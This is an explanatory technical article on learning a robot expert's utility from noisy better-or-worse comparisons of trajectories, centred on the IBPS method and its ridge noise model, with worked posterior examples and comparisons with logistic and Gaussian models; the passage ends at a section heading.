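# Learning an expert's utility from noisy better-or-worse judgements on trajectories

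## Learning what an expert wants from comparisons

Preference-based policy learning teaches a machine a behaviour by having a human expert compare its attempts. The machine, usually a real or simulated robot, shows the expert an attempt, and the expert says whether it is better or worse than an earlier one. The machine uses these answers to estimate what the expert values and looks for a behaviour that does well by that standard. The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Preference-based learning is for tasks where nobody can write the reward down beforehand as a number for each situation the robot may get into, which ordinary reinforcement learning requires.

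Swarm robotics is one source of such tasks, and it motivated *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), an early algorithm of this kind. The designer of a swarm knows what the robots should achieve together but not what reward each robot should get for its part, and cannot demonstrate the right behaviour. The designer can still judge the robots' behaviour by watching it. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) takes another example, from medicine, from earlier work. A reward function for a course of treatment has to assign a number to the patient's death. Any such number is fairly arbitrary, and only trial and error shows how it changes the optimal treatment.

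Even people who can demonstrate a task often do it badly. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) notes that robot arms with many joints are hard to steer by remote control, and cites a study in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they themselves drove. Ranking two behaviours is easier for the expert than writing a reward, giving a demonstration or correcting one.

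But each answer carries very little information. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, note that a learner that picks its own questions gains at most one bit per answer on average, which is enough to halve the remaining possibilities. An expert will tolerate perhaps a few dozen questions. With so few answers, a wrong one matters, and experts do give wrong ones. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Interactive Robot Education*, designed their 2013 method, Interactive Bayesian Policy Search (IBPS), to address this problem, and *Programming by Feedback* extended that work a year later.

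### Trajectories, features and utility

A policy is a rule that determines what the robot does in each state. Running the policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions that occurs. The expert sees and judges only trajectories, and the same policy can produce different ones on different runs because wheels slip and sensors misread.

The learner also does better to assign value to trajectories than to a policy's parameters. If the policy is a neural network, a tiny change to its weights can send the robot left around an obstacle instead of right, and everything afterwards may differ. In earlier experiments, Akrour and colleagues found that preferences are hard to learn as a function of the parameters, and they used descriptions of behaviour instead.

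To compare trajectories by calculation, the learner summarises each one as a list of numbers, its feature vector u:

u = Σ γ^i φ(s_i)

Here s_i is the state at step i, φ turns a state into a list of numbers, and γ is a discount factor, above 0 and at most 1, that makes later steps count for less when it is below 1. In the simplest case, φ puts a 1 in the slot for the current state and a 0 in every other. The vector u then holds the discounted time spent in each state, or the number of visits if γ = 1.

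For example, a robot might have three states, A, B and C, with γ = 0.5. If one trajectory runs A, B, C, C, the visit to A counts 1, the visit to B counts 0.5, and the two visits to C count 0.25 and 0.125, so u = (1, 0.5, 0.375). A second trajectory runs A, A, B, B and has u′ = (1.5, 0.375, 0).

The utility of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features, ⟨w,u⟩, where the vector w holds one weight per feature. With w = (0, 0.6, 0.8), which gives time in C the most weight, the first trajectory has utility 0.6 and the second 0.225. The difference, 0.375, is the margin z = ⟨w,u−u′⟩. A policy's utility is the average utility of the trajectories it may produce. When the features are visits to states, each weight is the reward for being in that state, so once the learner has chosen w, it can use any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

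A linear utility cannot represent every preference. Two trajectories with the same u get the same utility whatever the weights, so if an expert cares about something the features leave out (such as the order of visits when γ = 1), the expert's judgements will appear erratic under this model. The features need not come from an expert, though. APRIL grouped the robot's own sensor and motor readings into clusters and described a trajectory by the share of time it spent in each.

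The learner does not know w, and comparisons cannot reveal its length. If w ranks the first trajectory above the second, so does 2w, because multiplying w by a positive number does not change the sign of the margin. IBPS therefore considers only vectors of length one. These vectors form the surface of a sphere, which the learner searches for the direction of w.

The expert's mistakes don't reveal the scale of w, even though the expert presumably errs more often when the stakes are small, because the effect of scale can't be separated from that of the expert's reliability. In the common models where the chance of a correct answer rises smoothly with the margin, doubling w has exactly the same effect as doubling the reliability parameter. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) makes this point in terms of "temperature", the usual name for the inverse of that parameter.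 Fixing the length of w keeps the two apart, so that the direction of w represents what the expert wants and the noise model, which gives the probability of each answer, represents how well the expert's answers follow it.

### Keeping a distribution over the weights

A learner that admits it does not know w can spread its belief over all the candidates and revise it after each answer. Bayes' rule gives the revision:

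new belief in w ∝ old belief in w × probability of the answer given w

The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; the learner rescales the results so that they add up to one. IBPS starts with a uniform belief over the sphere. The distribution after each answer is called the posterior, and it becomes the old belief when the next answer arrives.

In the three-state robot example, suppose there are only two candidates, the w above and v = (0.8, 0.6, 0), which favours staying in A. Under v, the second trajectory is better by 0.325. The learner gives each candidate probability one half, and the expert says that the first trajectory is better. If experts never erred, this answer would rule out v. Suppose instead, with made-up figures, that the expert would give this answer with probability 0.9 if w were true and 0.2 if v were. Multiplying each figure by one half gives 0.45 and 0.10, which rescale to probabilities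 of 0.82 for w and 0.18 for v. The learner now strongly favours w, but later answers could still raise the probability of v.

An error-free answer divides the sphere in two and rules out one side, while a noisy answer only lowers the belief on that side. This Bayesian update is standard in the field. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) uses it with a smooth curve for the probability of an answer, to allow for occasional user errors. *CRED* (2026) also combines it with linear utility and a uniform prior. IBPS uses its own noise model, the ridge model, which allows mistakes only when the margin is small.

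An obvious alternative is to fit a single best w, as the method before APRIL did. It looked for a short vector that gave every preferred trajectory a clear lead over its rival, with a penalty for each comparison where the lead fell short. This copes with some contradictory answers, but Akrour and colleagues pointed out that the fitted vector gives zero weight to any state that no trajectory has visited yet, so it doesn't draw the robot towards new states. They replaced it with the set of all vectors that agree with every answer so far. They acknowledged that the expert's answers are probably noisy, but argued that there are so few answers compared with the number of features that some vector will always fit them all. That may well be true, but the method also needs the expert's true vector to stay in the set, and one wrong answer can remove it even if many other vectors remain. Unlike a posterior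 with a noise model, a method that only removes candidates cannot then recover the true vector.

Single-vector fitting is still used, but the two approaches can overlap. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) ends with one set of linear weights, from a linear program if the answers are error-free and from a statistical fit if they are noisy. In the noisy case, it also trains an ensemble of models and measures how much they disagree when it selects the next comparison. It seems hard for a learner to choose its questions without some record of uncertainty.

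Inverse reinforcement learning, which learns from demonstrations, often produces the same kind of linear utility but starts with much more information from the expert. In its classic form, the expert supplies an optimal or nearly optimal trajectory, and the learner looks for weights under which that trajectory scores higher than any the learner can produce. In APRIL and IBPS, the learner generates every trajectory, the first ones are usually poor, and the expert contributes only one bit per comparison. Demonstrations and comparisons can be combined, since Bayes' rule only requires a probability for whatever the human does. Bıyık starts the belief from a few demonstrations and then refines it with comparisons.

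### The IBPS loop

IBPS puts these pieces into a cycle:

1. The robot runs a policy and shows the expert one trajectory. The very first trajectory is random and serves only as something to compare with.
2. The expert says whether the new trajectory is "better" or "worse" than the best one so far.
3. The learner updates the posterior over w.
4. The learner chooses the next policy to show, using a criterion called expected utility of selection, which values a pair of trajectories by the one the expert would pick.
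5. The cycle repeats until someone stops it. The learner then returns the policy with the highest expected utility under the posterior.

In the trial with a physical robot, the expert touched its front sensors for "better" and its back sensors for "worse". The expert compares each new trajectory with the best so far, and so watches one demonstration per round instead of two. But the expert has to remember the best trajectory to make the comparison, and a mistaken "better" both distorts the posterior and makes a worse trajectory the standard for the next round.

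The policies in steps 4 and 5 can differ. The learner may show a policy because it is unsure about it and would gain from the answer, but the policy it returns should simply be good. The policy to return is easy to compute because utility is linear. The expected utility of a trajectory is ⟨w̄,u⟩, where w̄ is the average of w over the posterior, so the learner can plan as though w̄ were the true weights. It therefore doesn't need to resolve uncertainty about w that could not change its choice of policy. Akrour and colleagues were explicit that their aim was a good policy and that an accurate utility was only a means to it.

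### Where the expert's mistakes come in

Here, an expert with true weights w* makes a mistake when she calls the new trajectory better although w* gives it the lower utility, or worse although w* gives it the higher. The learner sees only her answers, never w*. Akrour and colleagues point out that the learner therefore cannot distinguish a competent user, whose preferences fit her goal, from one whose preferences are merely consistent with each other. A noise model can account for inconsistent answers, but not for a user who consistently prefers the wrong thing.

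The expert's judgements are likely to be inconsistent early in a run, when both trajectories are bad and the expert may lose interest in which is worse. Inconsistency is also likely near the end, when both trajectories are good and the difference is hard to see.

A learner can allow for the expert's mistakes in three places. The first is the update, where it can give a "wrong" answer some probability under each w instead of none, as in the example above. The second is the choice of query. To judge whether a pair of trajectories is worth showing, the learner has to predict the answer, and it can predict what either an unerring expert or this fallible one would say. The third is the utility that the learner finally maximises. If a shopper takes home whichever product she picks, she loses utility as soon as she picks the worse one. A robot's expert receives nothing until the end, when the learner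 returns a policy, so a wrong pick does its harm through what the learner comes to believe and through the trajectory it keeps as the standard.

Papers differ on where they account for noise in the expert's answers. APRIL leaves it out. Mirenzi and Admoni's learner lowers its belief in weights that an answer contradicts rather than ruling them out, but their mathematical analysis assumes error-free answers. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot uses a noise model to update its beliefs about the weights, then picks the query whose answer it expects to be most informative about them. That expected information also depends on how noisy the answer will be.

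In IBPS and *Programming by Feedback*, the learner allows for expert error when it interprets an answer, but chooses the next behaviour as though the expert's next answer were certain to be right. Akrour and colleagues made this simplification knowingly, because the noiseless calculation is much easier and they could prove a bound on how much it loses in their criterion. Whether that bound is small enough to ignore depends on how large a mistake the noise model allows and whether real experts' errors fit the model.

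## How one judgement updates the posterior

In IBPS, the probability of an answer under a candidate w depends only on the margin z between the new trajectory, u, and the best one so far, u′. The ridge model turns this margin into a probability that the expert says "better", and the probability of "worse" is one minus that.

### The ridge model with a known threshold

The model has a single parameter, a threshold δ above zero. For a fixed δ, Akrour and colleagues define the probability that the expert prefers u as follows:

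P(u preferred | w, δ) =
- 1/2 + z/(2δ) if |z| < δ
- 1 if z ≥ δ
- 0 if z ≤ −δ

Plotted against the margin, this is a straight ramp that rises from 0 at −δ to 1 at δ, with a flat stretch on each side. Take δ = 0.4. If the new trajectory is better by 0.1, the expert says so with probability 0.625 and errs three times in eight. If it is better by 0.3, she errs one time in eight, and from 0.4 upwards she never errs. (The poster that Akrour and colleagues made for the 2014 paper has (1+z)/2 for the sloping part, which is correct only when δ = 1.)

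The same rule describes an expert who perceives the margin z with an error e, drawn uniformly from between −δ and δ, and says "better" whenever z + e is positive. Her chance of saying "better" is then (z+δ)/(2δ), which is the same ramp. So δ is the largest amount by which she can misjudge a difference in utility.

In this model, the probability of a mistake depends only on the margin. Two bad trajectories with nearly equal utility are therefore as hard to compare as two good ones, which fits Akrour and colleagues' expectation that comparisons would be hardest early and late in a run. An expert who misremembers the earlier trajectory could make a mistake at any margin, but the ramp does not account for such mistakes.

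### Averaging over the threshold

The learner does not know δ, so IBPS treats it as uniformly distributed between 0 and an upper limit M and averages the ramp over that range. Akrour and colleagues give the calculation in the 2014 paper. For a margin z between 0 and M, the calculation splits the range of δ at z.

For thresholds below z, the margin is larger than the threshold and the expert is certain to be right. This part of the range contributes

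∫ from 0 to z of 1 dδ = z

For thresholds above z, the ramp applies:

∫ from z to M of (1/2 + z/(2δ)) dδ = (M − z)/2 + (z/2) ln(M/z)

Adding the two parts gives (M + z)/2 + (z/2) ln(M/z). The average is this sum divided by M, the length of the range:

P(u preferred | w) = 1/2 + (z/2M)(1 + ln(M/|z|))

The absolute value makes the formula work for negative margins too. When z is negative, thresholds below |z| contribute 0 instead of |z|, and the ramp lies below one half, so P is one minus its value at |z|. As z approaches 0, the logarithm grows without bound, but z times the logarithm shrinks to zero, so P = 1/2 at z = 0. When |z| exceeds M, the learner replaces z with M if z is positive or −M if it is negative, which gives exactly 1 or 0.

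The table compares this average with the ramp for an expert whose threshold is always M.

| z/M | P, averaged over δ | P, if δ = M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.665 | 0.550 |
| 0.25 | 0.798 | 0.625 |
| 0.5 | 0.923 | 0.750 |
| 0.75 | 0.983 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging over the thresholds makes the expert look much more reliable than M alone would suggest, because many of the thresholds in the range are small. When two trajectories differ in utility by half of M, the average chance of a mistake is about 8%, compared with 25% in the worst case, where the threshold is M.

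### The posterior after several judgements

IBPS treats the answers as independent once w is given, so the learner multiplies one factor per answer:

p(w | answers 1 to t) ∝ P(z_1) × P(z_2) × … × P(z_t)

Each z_i is the utility under w of the trajectory the expert preferred in judgement i, minus the utility under w of the other trajectory. It is positive when the preferred trajectory has the higher utility under w. The uniform prior cancels when the posterior is normalised, and the order of the judgements does not affect the result.

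Suppose trajectories have two features and the learner considers only three candidate weight vectors, A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (0, 1), each with probability one third. The expert's true weights are B, and M = 0.5.

In the first judgement, the two trajectories differ by u−u′ = (−0.1, 0.2), and the expert says "better". The margin under B is 0.6 × (−0.1) + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.1, so z/M = 0.2 and the factor is 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 + ln 5) = 0.761.

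| Candidate | Margin z | z/M | Factor | Belief before × factor | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.239 | 0.080 | 0.127 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.761 | 0.254 | 0.404 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.883 | 0.294 | 0.469 |

The expert's answer was right, but C now has a higher probability than B. The difference in utility between the trajectories is larger under C, so C assigns a higher probability to the answer "better". Any noise model in which mistakes become rarer as the margin grows has this effect, and it can temporarily put a wrong candidate ahead of the true one. A learner that assumed the expert never makes mistakes would have ruled out A and left B and C equally probable.

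In the second judgement, u−u′ = (0.3, −0.1), and the expert again says "better", which is again right.

| Candidate | Margin z | z/M | Factor | Belief before × factor | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.953 | 0.121 | 0.224 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.761 | 0.307 | 0.569 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.239 | 0.112 | 0.207 |

B is the only candidate that agrees with both answers, and it now has the highest probability. The learner that assumed an unerring expert would be certain of B, whereas the IBPS learner gives it 57% because it allows for mistakes, even though the expert has made none. The gap is large here because both margins under B are only a fifth of M, and at that distance the probability of a mistake under the model is about one in four.

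*On-board Robot Interactive Training*, a companion paper by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, describes the same noise model under the system name MAY. There, an expert who cannot choose can touch the robot's side sensors to report that neither trajectory was better. The learner then enters both answers, u over u′ and u′ over u, and multiplies its belief by P(z) × P(−z). This product is largest when the margin is zero, so belief moves towards weights that give the two trajectories equal utility. If the expert had said "neither" in the first judgement above, A and B would each have risen to 0.390 and C would have dropped to 0.221.

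The device is convenient but not quite Bayes' rule. For each w, the probabilities of the possible answers should add up to one, but with three answers these factors add up to 1 + P(z)P(−z), which varies with w.

### A fresh threshold for every judgement

The product of factors depends on an assumption about δ that is easy to overlook. IBPS supposes that the expert has a new threshold δ_i for each judgement, drawn afresh from the range 0 to M. The obvious alternative is an expert with a single hidden threshold δ*, which stays the same throughout. The two assumptions put the averaging in different places:

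fresh thresholds: p(w) ∝ product over i of [average over δ_i of P(answer i | w, δ_i)]

one fixed threshold: p(w) ∝ average over δ* of [product over i of P(answer i | w, δ*)]

If a single fixed threshold δ* applies to every answer, each answer is evidence about δ* and so affects how the learner interprets the others. Akrour and colleagues rejected a fixed threshold because one abnormally large mistake could keep the learner from finding a utility that fits the other answers.

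Suppose, with M = 0.5, that the expert makes one mistake at a margin of 0.4 under her true weights, then answers correctly ten times at a margin of 0.3. If the threshold is fixed, the true weights remain possible only with thresholds above 0.4, where each correct answer has a probability of at most 0.875. The ten correct answers then multiply the belief in the true weights by at most 0.26. With a fresh threshold for each judgement, the mistake multiplies that belief by a small factor once, but each correct answer has a probability of 0.953, so the ten together multiply it by 0.62. A rival vector that explains all eleven answers with comfortable margins would therefore gain much more belief relative to the true weights under the fixed threshold.

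Under either assumption, the true weights keep some probability if the expert makes a mistake at a margin smaller than M, so the fixed threshold mostly slows learning rather than preventing it. A mistake at a margin of M or more multiplies the probability of the true weights by zero under both assumptions.

Akrour and colleagues conceded that fresh thresholds could slow learning from a consistent expert. In the three-candidate example the slowdown is small. After the two correct answers, B has a probability of 0.569 with fresh thresholds, compared with 0.590 if the learner assumes a single fixed threshold, also uniform between 0 and 0.5. Their other argument for fresh thresholds is that the task, the expert's understanding of it, or her preferences may change during a run. In the 2014 paper, Akrour and colleagues added that several users might take turns giving feedback in one run. A varying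 threshold suits users with different levels of skill. It is less clear that it suits a change of preferences, since the posterior still assumes that all the answers reflect one w and only treats the outdated ones as possible mistakes.

Because each threshold is new, nothing the learner finds out about δ_i carries over to δ_{i+1}, so IBPS does not learn how reliable the expert is. The curve that links margin to mistakes depends only on M, which the designer sets by hand. Even after forty contradictory answers, the learner uses the same curve for the forty-first as it used for the first. The predicted chance of a mistake on a particular pair does change, because the learner's belief about the margin changes.

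The update does not learn the expert's reliability. To do so, the learner would have to carry something like δ* or M from one answer to the next and revise it. An answer does contain some information about its own threshold, but the formula immediately averages over that threshold. In the 2013 paper, however, Akrour and colleagues write that the robot estimates the noise model on board and gradually models the expert's competence as well as her preferences. Sebag's 2013 talk on the same work, *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, also describes δ_t as estimated in each iteration. *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, also by Akrour and colleagues, is more accurate. It says that averaging over δ spares the designer from having to adjust it, and it calls M a hyper-parameter, meaning a number that the designer fixes before learning starts.

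### Setting M

M is the smallest margin at which the designer is sure that the expert cannot be wrong. Akrour and colleagues regard M as more intuitive than the parameters of the usual noise models because it is in the same unit as utility. In their example, each feature vector lists the share of time spent in each state, so its entries add up to 1. Since w has length 1, no margin can then exceed √2, about 1.41. A margin reaches √2 only if one trajectory spends all its time in one state, the other spends all its time in another, and w gives those two states weights of equal size and opposite sign. Setting M = √2/2 therefore means that the expert cannot confuse two trajectories whose utilities differ by more than half the largest possible difference. For the trial with a physical robot, they chose M = 1/2, about 35% of the maximum.

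These figures depend on how the features are scaled, so anyone who reuses a value of M from another task has to check the scaling first. In that trial each trajectory lasted 80 steps and the discount factor was 0.95, so its discounted visits add up to about 19.7. Akrour and colleagues divided the entries by this total so that they sum to 1. Without that step, every margin would have been almost twenty times as large, M = 1/2 would have had the effect of M = 0.025, and nearly every answer would have counted as certain.

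The number of features also affects the size of the update. On a sphere with many dimensions, most vectors are nearly at right angles to any given u−u′, so most candidates give small margins. With 16 states, as in the robot trial, a typical margin under the uniform starting belief is a quarter of the length of u−u′. If that length is 0.3 and M = 1/2, a typical margin is about 0.075, and the factor is about 0.72 for a candidate that agrees with the answer and 0.28 for one that disagrees. The learner's first updates are therefore moderate, even though the expert may find the comparison easy.

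The three-candidate example shows how much M can matter. The table gives the belief in B after the same two correct answers for different values of M.

| M | Belief in B after two correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.771 |
| 0.5 | 0.569 |
| 1 | 0.454 |

At M = 0.1 all the margins in the example reach the limit, and the learner behaves as though the expert could not err. At M = 1 it learns little more than that B is the most likely of the three. A designer who is unsure of M has reason to set it high, because too small an M can make the learner permanently discard the true weights, whereas too large an M means it needs more questions. Akrour and colleagues tried the values 1/4, 1/2 and 1 in their simulations, and never gave the learner a smaller M than the simulated expert had.

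### Comparison with the Gaussian and logistic curves

Most other work uses one of two smooth curves. In the Gaussian model, the expert perceives the margin with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ, and so prefers u with probability Φ(z/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The logistic model gives the probability as 1/(1+e^(−γz)), where γ is the reliability parameter, not the discount factor. Wirth and colleagues (2017), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Survey*, list both alongside the averaged ridge curve, which they call "integrated piecewise". They also describe the Gaussian model of Wilson and colleagues, in which the margin measures how much closer a policy's own behaviour comes to one trajectory than to the other, rather than a difference in utility.

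Akrour and colleagues describe their curve as very similar to the Gaussian one, and it is over most of the range. The table sets σ = 0.35M and γ = 5/M, which makes the three curves agree at M/2.

| z/M | Averaged ridge | Logistic, γ = 5/M | Gaussian, σ = 0.35M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.665 | 0.622 | 0.612 |
| 0.25 | 0.798 | 0.777 | 0.762 |
| 0.5 | 0.923 | 0.924 | 0.923 |
| 0.75 | 0.983 | 0.977 | 0.984 |
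| 1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

An expert would have to answer a great many questions before we could tell from her mistakes which of these curves fits best. The differences that matter for the learner are at the two ends of the curves.

The ridge curve reaches certainty at a margin of M. The other two curves only approach it, so under them a candidate that disagrees with an answer always keeps some probability. At a margin of −2M, the logistic curve still gives about 0.00005, and a candidate with that factor could recover after enough favourable answers, which is impossible after a factor of zero.

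Near zero, the ridge curve is much steeper than the logistic curve. Its slope is ln(M/|z|)/(2M), which grows without limit as the margin approaches zero because the averaging includes very small thresholds, for which the ramp is almost vertical. The logistic curve is also steepest at zero, but its slope there is only γ/4. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) gives 0.25 for γ = 1. The infinite slope has little effect on the probabilities. At one hundredth of M, the ridge curve gives 0.528 and the logistic curve 0.512. But it does rule out some computational methods, such as the extended Kalman filter used in *Subspace Inference*. That filter replaces the curve with its tangent at the current estimate, and the ridge curve has no usable tangent at zero margin.

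The curves also differ, less visibly, just below zero. The logistic and Gaussian curves are log-concave, which means that their logarithms never bend upwards. The value of a log-concave curve midway between two margins is never lower than the geometric mean of its values at those margins (the square root of their product). The ridge curve is not log-concave. Its values at margins of −0.2M and 0 are 0.239 and 0.5, which have a geometric mean of 0.346, but its value at the midpoint, −0.1M, is only 0.335. Its logarithm bends upwards between about −0.17M and 0.

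This matters because multiplying log-concave factors gives another log-concave function, which has a single peak. A product of ridge factors can have more than one. Suppose that two answers conflict, so that moving w in some direction raises one margin from −0.2M to 0 and lowers the other from 0 to −0.2M. At either end, the product of the two factors is 0.5 × 0.239 = 0.120. Halfway along, it is 0.335 × 0.335 = 0.112. The belief dips in the middle, so the learner favours two separate groups of candidates. With the logistic curve from the table, the product is 0.134 at the ends and 0.143 in the middle, so the learner favours a compromise between the two answers.

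Separate peaks make a posterior harder to sample from, because a sampler that moves in small steps can get stuck on one. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) describes a learner that replaces the probability of an answer with a log-concave approximation purely to speed up sampling. According to Wirth and colleagues, Kupcsik and colleagues obtained their posterior by convex optimisation, starting from a Gaussian curve, which was more efficient than Akrour and colleagues' sampling. However, the single-peak guarantee holds only when w ranges over a convex region, such as a solid ball. The surface of a sphere is not convex, so IBPS could not have relied on the guarantee even with a logistic curve.

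Akrour and colleagues justified the ridge model mainly by noting that they could average over its unknown parameter exactly. The logistic curve also has a closed-form average, ln((1+e^(Gz))/2)/(Gz), when γ is uniform between 0 and some limit G. With this average, the chance of a mistake falls only in proportion to 1/z, so mistakes remain possible however large the margin. The ridge model has the advantage of a hard limit M, which Akrour and colleagues used to prove their bound on what the learner loses by ignoring noise when it chooses the next behaviour.

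### Computing the posterior over the whole sphere

With three candidates, we can update the posterior by hand. Over a whole sphere in 16 or 25 dimensions, a formula gives the posterior's density at any point, but not the averages the learner needs, such as the mean weights w̄. These averages are integrals over the sphere. IBPS approximates them with particles, which are sample vectors scattered over the sphere, each with its own weight.

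The learner starts with n equally weighted vectors, called particles, drawn uniformly from the sphere. After each answer, it multiplies each particle's weight by that particle's factor P(z), then rescales the weights to add up to one. A weighted average over the particles then approximates an average over the posterior. The calculation is the same as in the three-candidate example, but with thousands of candidates.

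The trouble is that the particles stay where they are while the posterior shrinks around the favoured region. If each answer ruled out half of the sphere, 10,000 particles would dwindle to about ten after ten answers. The ridge factors act more gently, but over time most of the weight still collects on a few particles. To detect this, the learner computes an effective number of particles from the rescaled weights p_i:

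effective number = 1 / (p_1² + p_2² + … + p_n²)

This is n when the weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight. In the three-candidate example, it starts at 3 and falls to 2.50 after the first judgement and 2.40 after the second.

When the effective number falls below n/r, where r is a constant greater than 1, IBPS draws a new set of particles from the current posterior. In their grid-world simulation, Akrour and colleagues used n = 10,000 and r = 5, so the learner resampled whenever fewer than 2,000 particles were effective. It draws the new set with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, a random walk that visits each region of the sphere in proportion to its posterior probability:

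1. Start from the particle with the highest weight.
2. Choose a radius d at random between 0.4 and 3, and pick a point uniformly from the solid ball of radius d around the current vector w.
3. Rescale that point to length one, which puts it back on the sphere as the proposed vector w′.
4. Move to w′ if its posterior is at least as high as that of w. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and stay at w if the move fails.
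5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 500n steps, here five million, then keep n of the vectors and discard the rest.

In general, a walk of this kind must also correct for proposals that are more likely in one direction than the other. The IBPS proposal needs no correction, because the chance of proposing w′ from w depends only on the distance between them and is the same in reverse. The learner also doesn't have to compute the posterior's normalizing constant, which cancels in the ratio. It needs only the value of the product of the ridge factors at w and w′, so the infinite slope at zero margin isn't a problem.

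The wide range of radii probably helps the walk move between separate peaks. In 25 dimensions, a radius of 0.4 typically turns the vector by about 20 degrees and a radius of 3 by about 70 degrees, so the walk can jump between distant regions. Once the posterior is narrow, though, most such jumps land where the probability is low and the walk stays where it is, which may be why the chain takes 500 steps for every vector it keeps.

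After resampling, the particles are already distributed according to all the answers so far. The learner therefore gives them equal weights again and multiplies in only the factors from later answers.

Akrour and colleagues learned from experience that resampling was necessary. When they ran a grid-world task without it in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, a quarter of the runs had still not reached the target behaviour after 60 answers. They blamed the limited number of particles and the steep decline of the weights. For the physical robot, with 16 states and only a handful of answers, 50,000 particles were enough without resampling.

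Random walks of this sort are common with other noise models too. The learner in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* samples its weights with adaptive Metropolis, in which the walk adjusts its step size as it goes. Wirth and colleagues say that approximating a posterior this way takes a lot of computation, and *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* notes that a learner is slow if it samples afresh and then optimises its next question after every answer. The problems in the 2014 paper were small enough to keep the computing time manageable. Akrour and colleagues reported less than a minute of computing per run on a 2.4 GHz processor for every task except the one on the humanoid robot Nao, which took ten minutes.

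## What one mistaken judgement does

If a learner assumes that the expert never errs, each answer rules out half of the sphere for good. The answer multiplies a candidate's posterior weight by 1 if the candidate agrees with it and by 0 if not, so a single disagreement removes a candidate no matter how many other answers it fits.

In the three-candidate example, the first judgement removes A and the second removes C, which leaves B, the expert's true weights. Suppose the learner now shows the first pair again, with u−u′ = (−0.1, 0.2), and the expert wrongly says "worse". This removes B too, so no candidate remains and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. Adding candidates wouldn't help, because no weight vector can rank one trajectory both above and below the other.

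This failure is at least easy to notice. If the expert instead gets the first judgement wrong and the second right, A is consistent with both answers, so the learner becomes certain of A with no sign of the mistake. The same thing happens if the learner considers all unit vectors, which form a circle when there are two features. Two correct answers leave a 45-degree arc that contains B, but if the first answer is wrong, the remaining arc is 135 degrees and does not contain B.

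The algebra mostly supports the argument that Akrour and colleagues made for APRIL, that some vector will always fit a few answers about many features. If the differences u−u′ are linearly independent, which requires no more pairs than features, some vector gives every pair whatever margin we like. This holds whether the answers are right or wrong, so in a short run with many features, finding a vector that fits all the answers is no evidence that they are correct.

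### A small mistake and its correction

In judgement 3 the expert wrongly says "worse". The learner shows her the same pair in judgement 4, and she correctly says "better". The ridge model with M = 0.5 handles the repeated pair without trouble.

| Candidate | Belief after judgement 2 | Factor for "worse" | Belief after judgement 3 | Factor for "better" | Belief after judgement 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
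| A | 0.224 | 0.761 | 0.515 | 0.239 | 0.246 |
| B | 0.569 | 0.239 | 0.411 | 0.761 | 0.625 |
| C | 0.207 | 0.117 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.129 |

The mistake puts A ahead but leaves B with a belief of 0.411, and one correct answer puts B back in front. In one run with a physical robot, Akrour and colleagues saw the IBPS learner recover in much the same way from a real mistake by the expert.

The learner ends up with more belief in B than it had before the mistake, even though it has received one wrong answer and one right answer about the same pair. For both A and B, the two factors multiply to 0.239 × 0.761 = 0.182, so the ratio between them returns to its value before the mistake. For C the product is only 0.103, because the margin is larger under C and an expert is less likely to contradict herself about a pair that differs clearly. The contradiction is therefore evidence that the two trajectories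 are close in utility.

If the first judgement is the mistaken one, the ridge learner does worse at first. After two answers it gives A 0.776, B 0.195 and C 0.030. But the order of answers doesn't affect the product, so after one correct answer on the first pair its values match the middle column of the table, and after a second they match the last column.

### A large mistake

This example starts from the posterior after judgement 2. The learner shows a pair with u−u′ = (0.5, 0.4). The first trajectory is better under all three candidates, by 0.5 under A, 0.62 under B and 0.4 under C, but the expert says "worse", perhaps because she touched the wrong sensor. The table gives the resulting belief under three noise models: the ridge model with M = 0.5, the logistic model with γ = 10, and a model in which the expert errs 10% of the time regardless of the margin.

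| Candidate | Margin | Belief before | Ridge | Logistic | Constant 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.224 | 0 | 0.235 | 0.224 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.569 | 0 | 0.181 | 0.569 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.207 | 1 | 0.585 | 0.207 |

Under the ridge model, A and B get a factor of zero because their margins are at least M. C also disagrees with the answer and gets a factor of only 0.011, but all the belief moves to C because every other factor is zero. No later answer can restore belief in B. The outcome is better with the full circle of vectors, but still bad, because the answer rules out every vector between A and a point 24 degrees beyond B. Later correct answers can move the belief up to the edge of that gap but never into it.

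The logistic model also puts B last, but still gives it a probability of 0.181. Asking the same question again hardly helps. A correct answer raises B only to 0.182, because that answer was already almost certain under all three candidates. The correction in judgement 4 worked because the probability of the answer differed between candidates. To recover from the large mistake, the learner has to return to pairs that separate the candidates. Two correct answers on each of the first two pairs in the example would bring B back to 0.517, ahead of C at 0.329.

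Under the constant-rate model, the answer has no effect, because every candidate gives "worse" the same probability, 0.1, and this common factor cancels when the learner rescales. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) includes three possible models of a user's answers: this one, the logistic model and one with no mistakes.

### How much a disagreement costs

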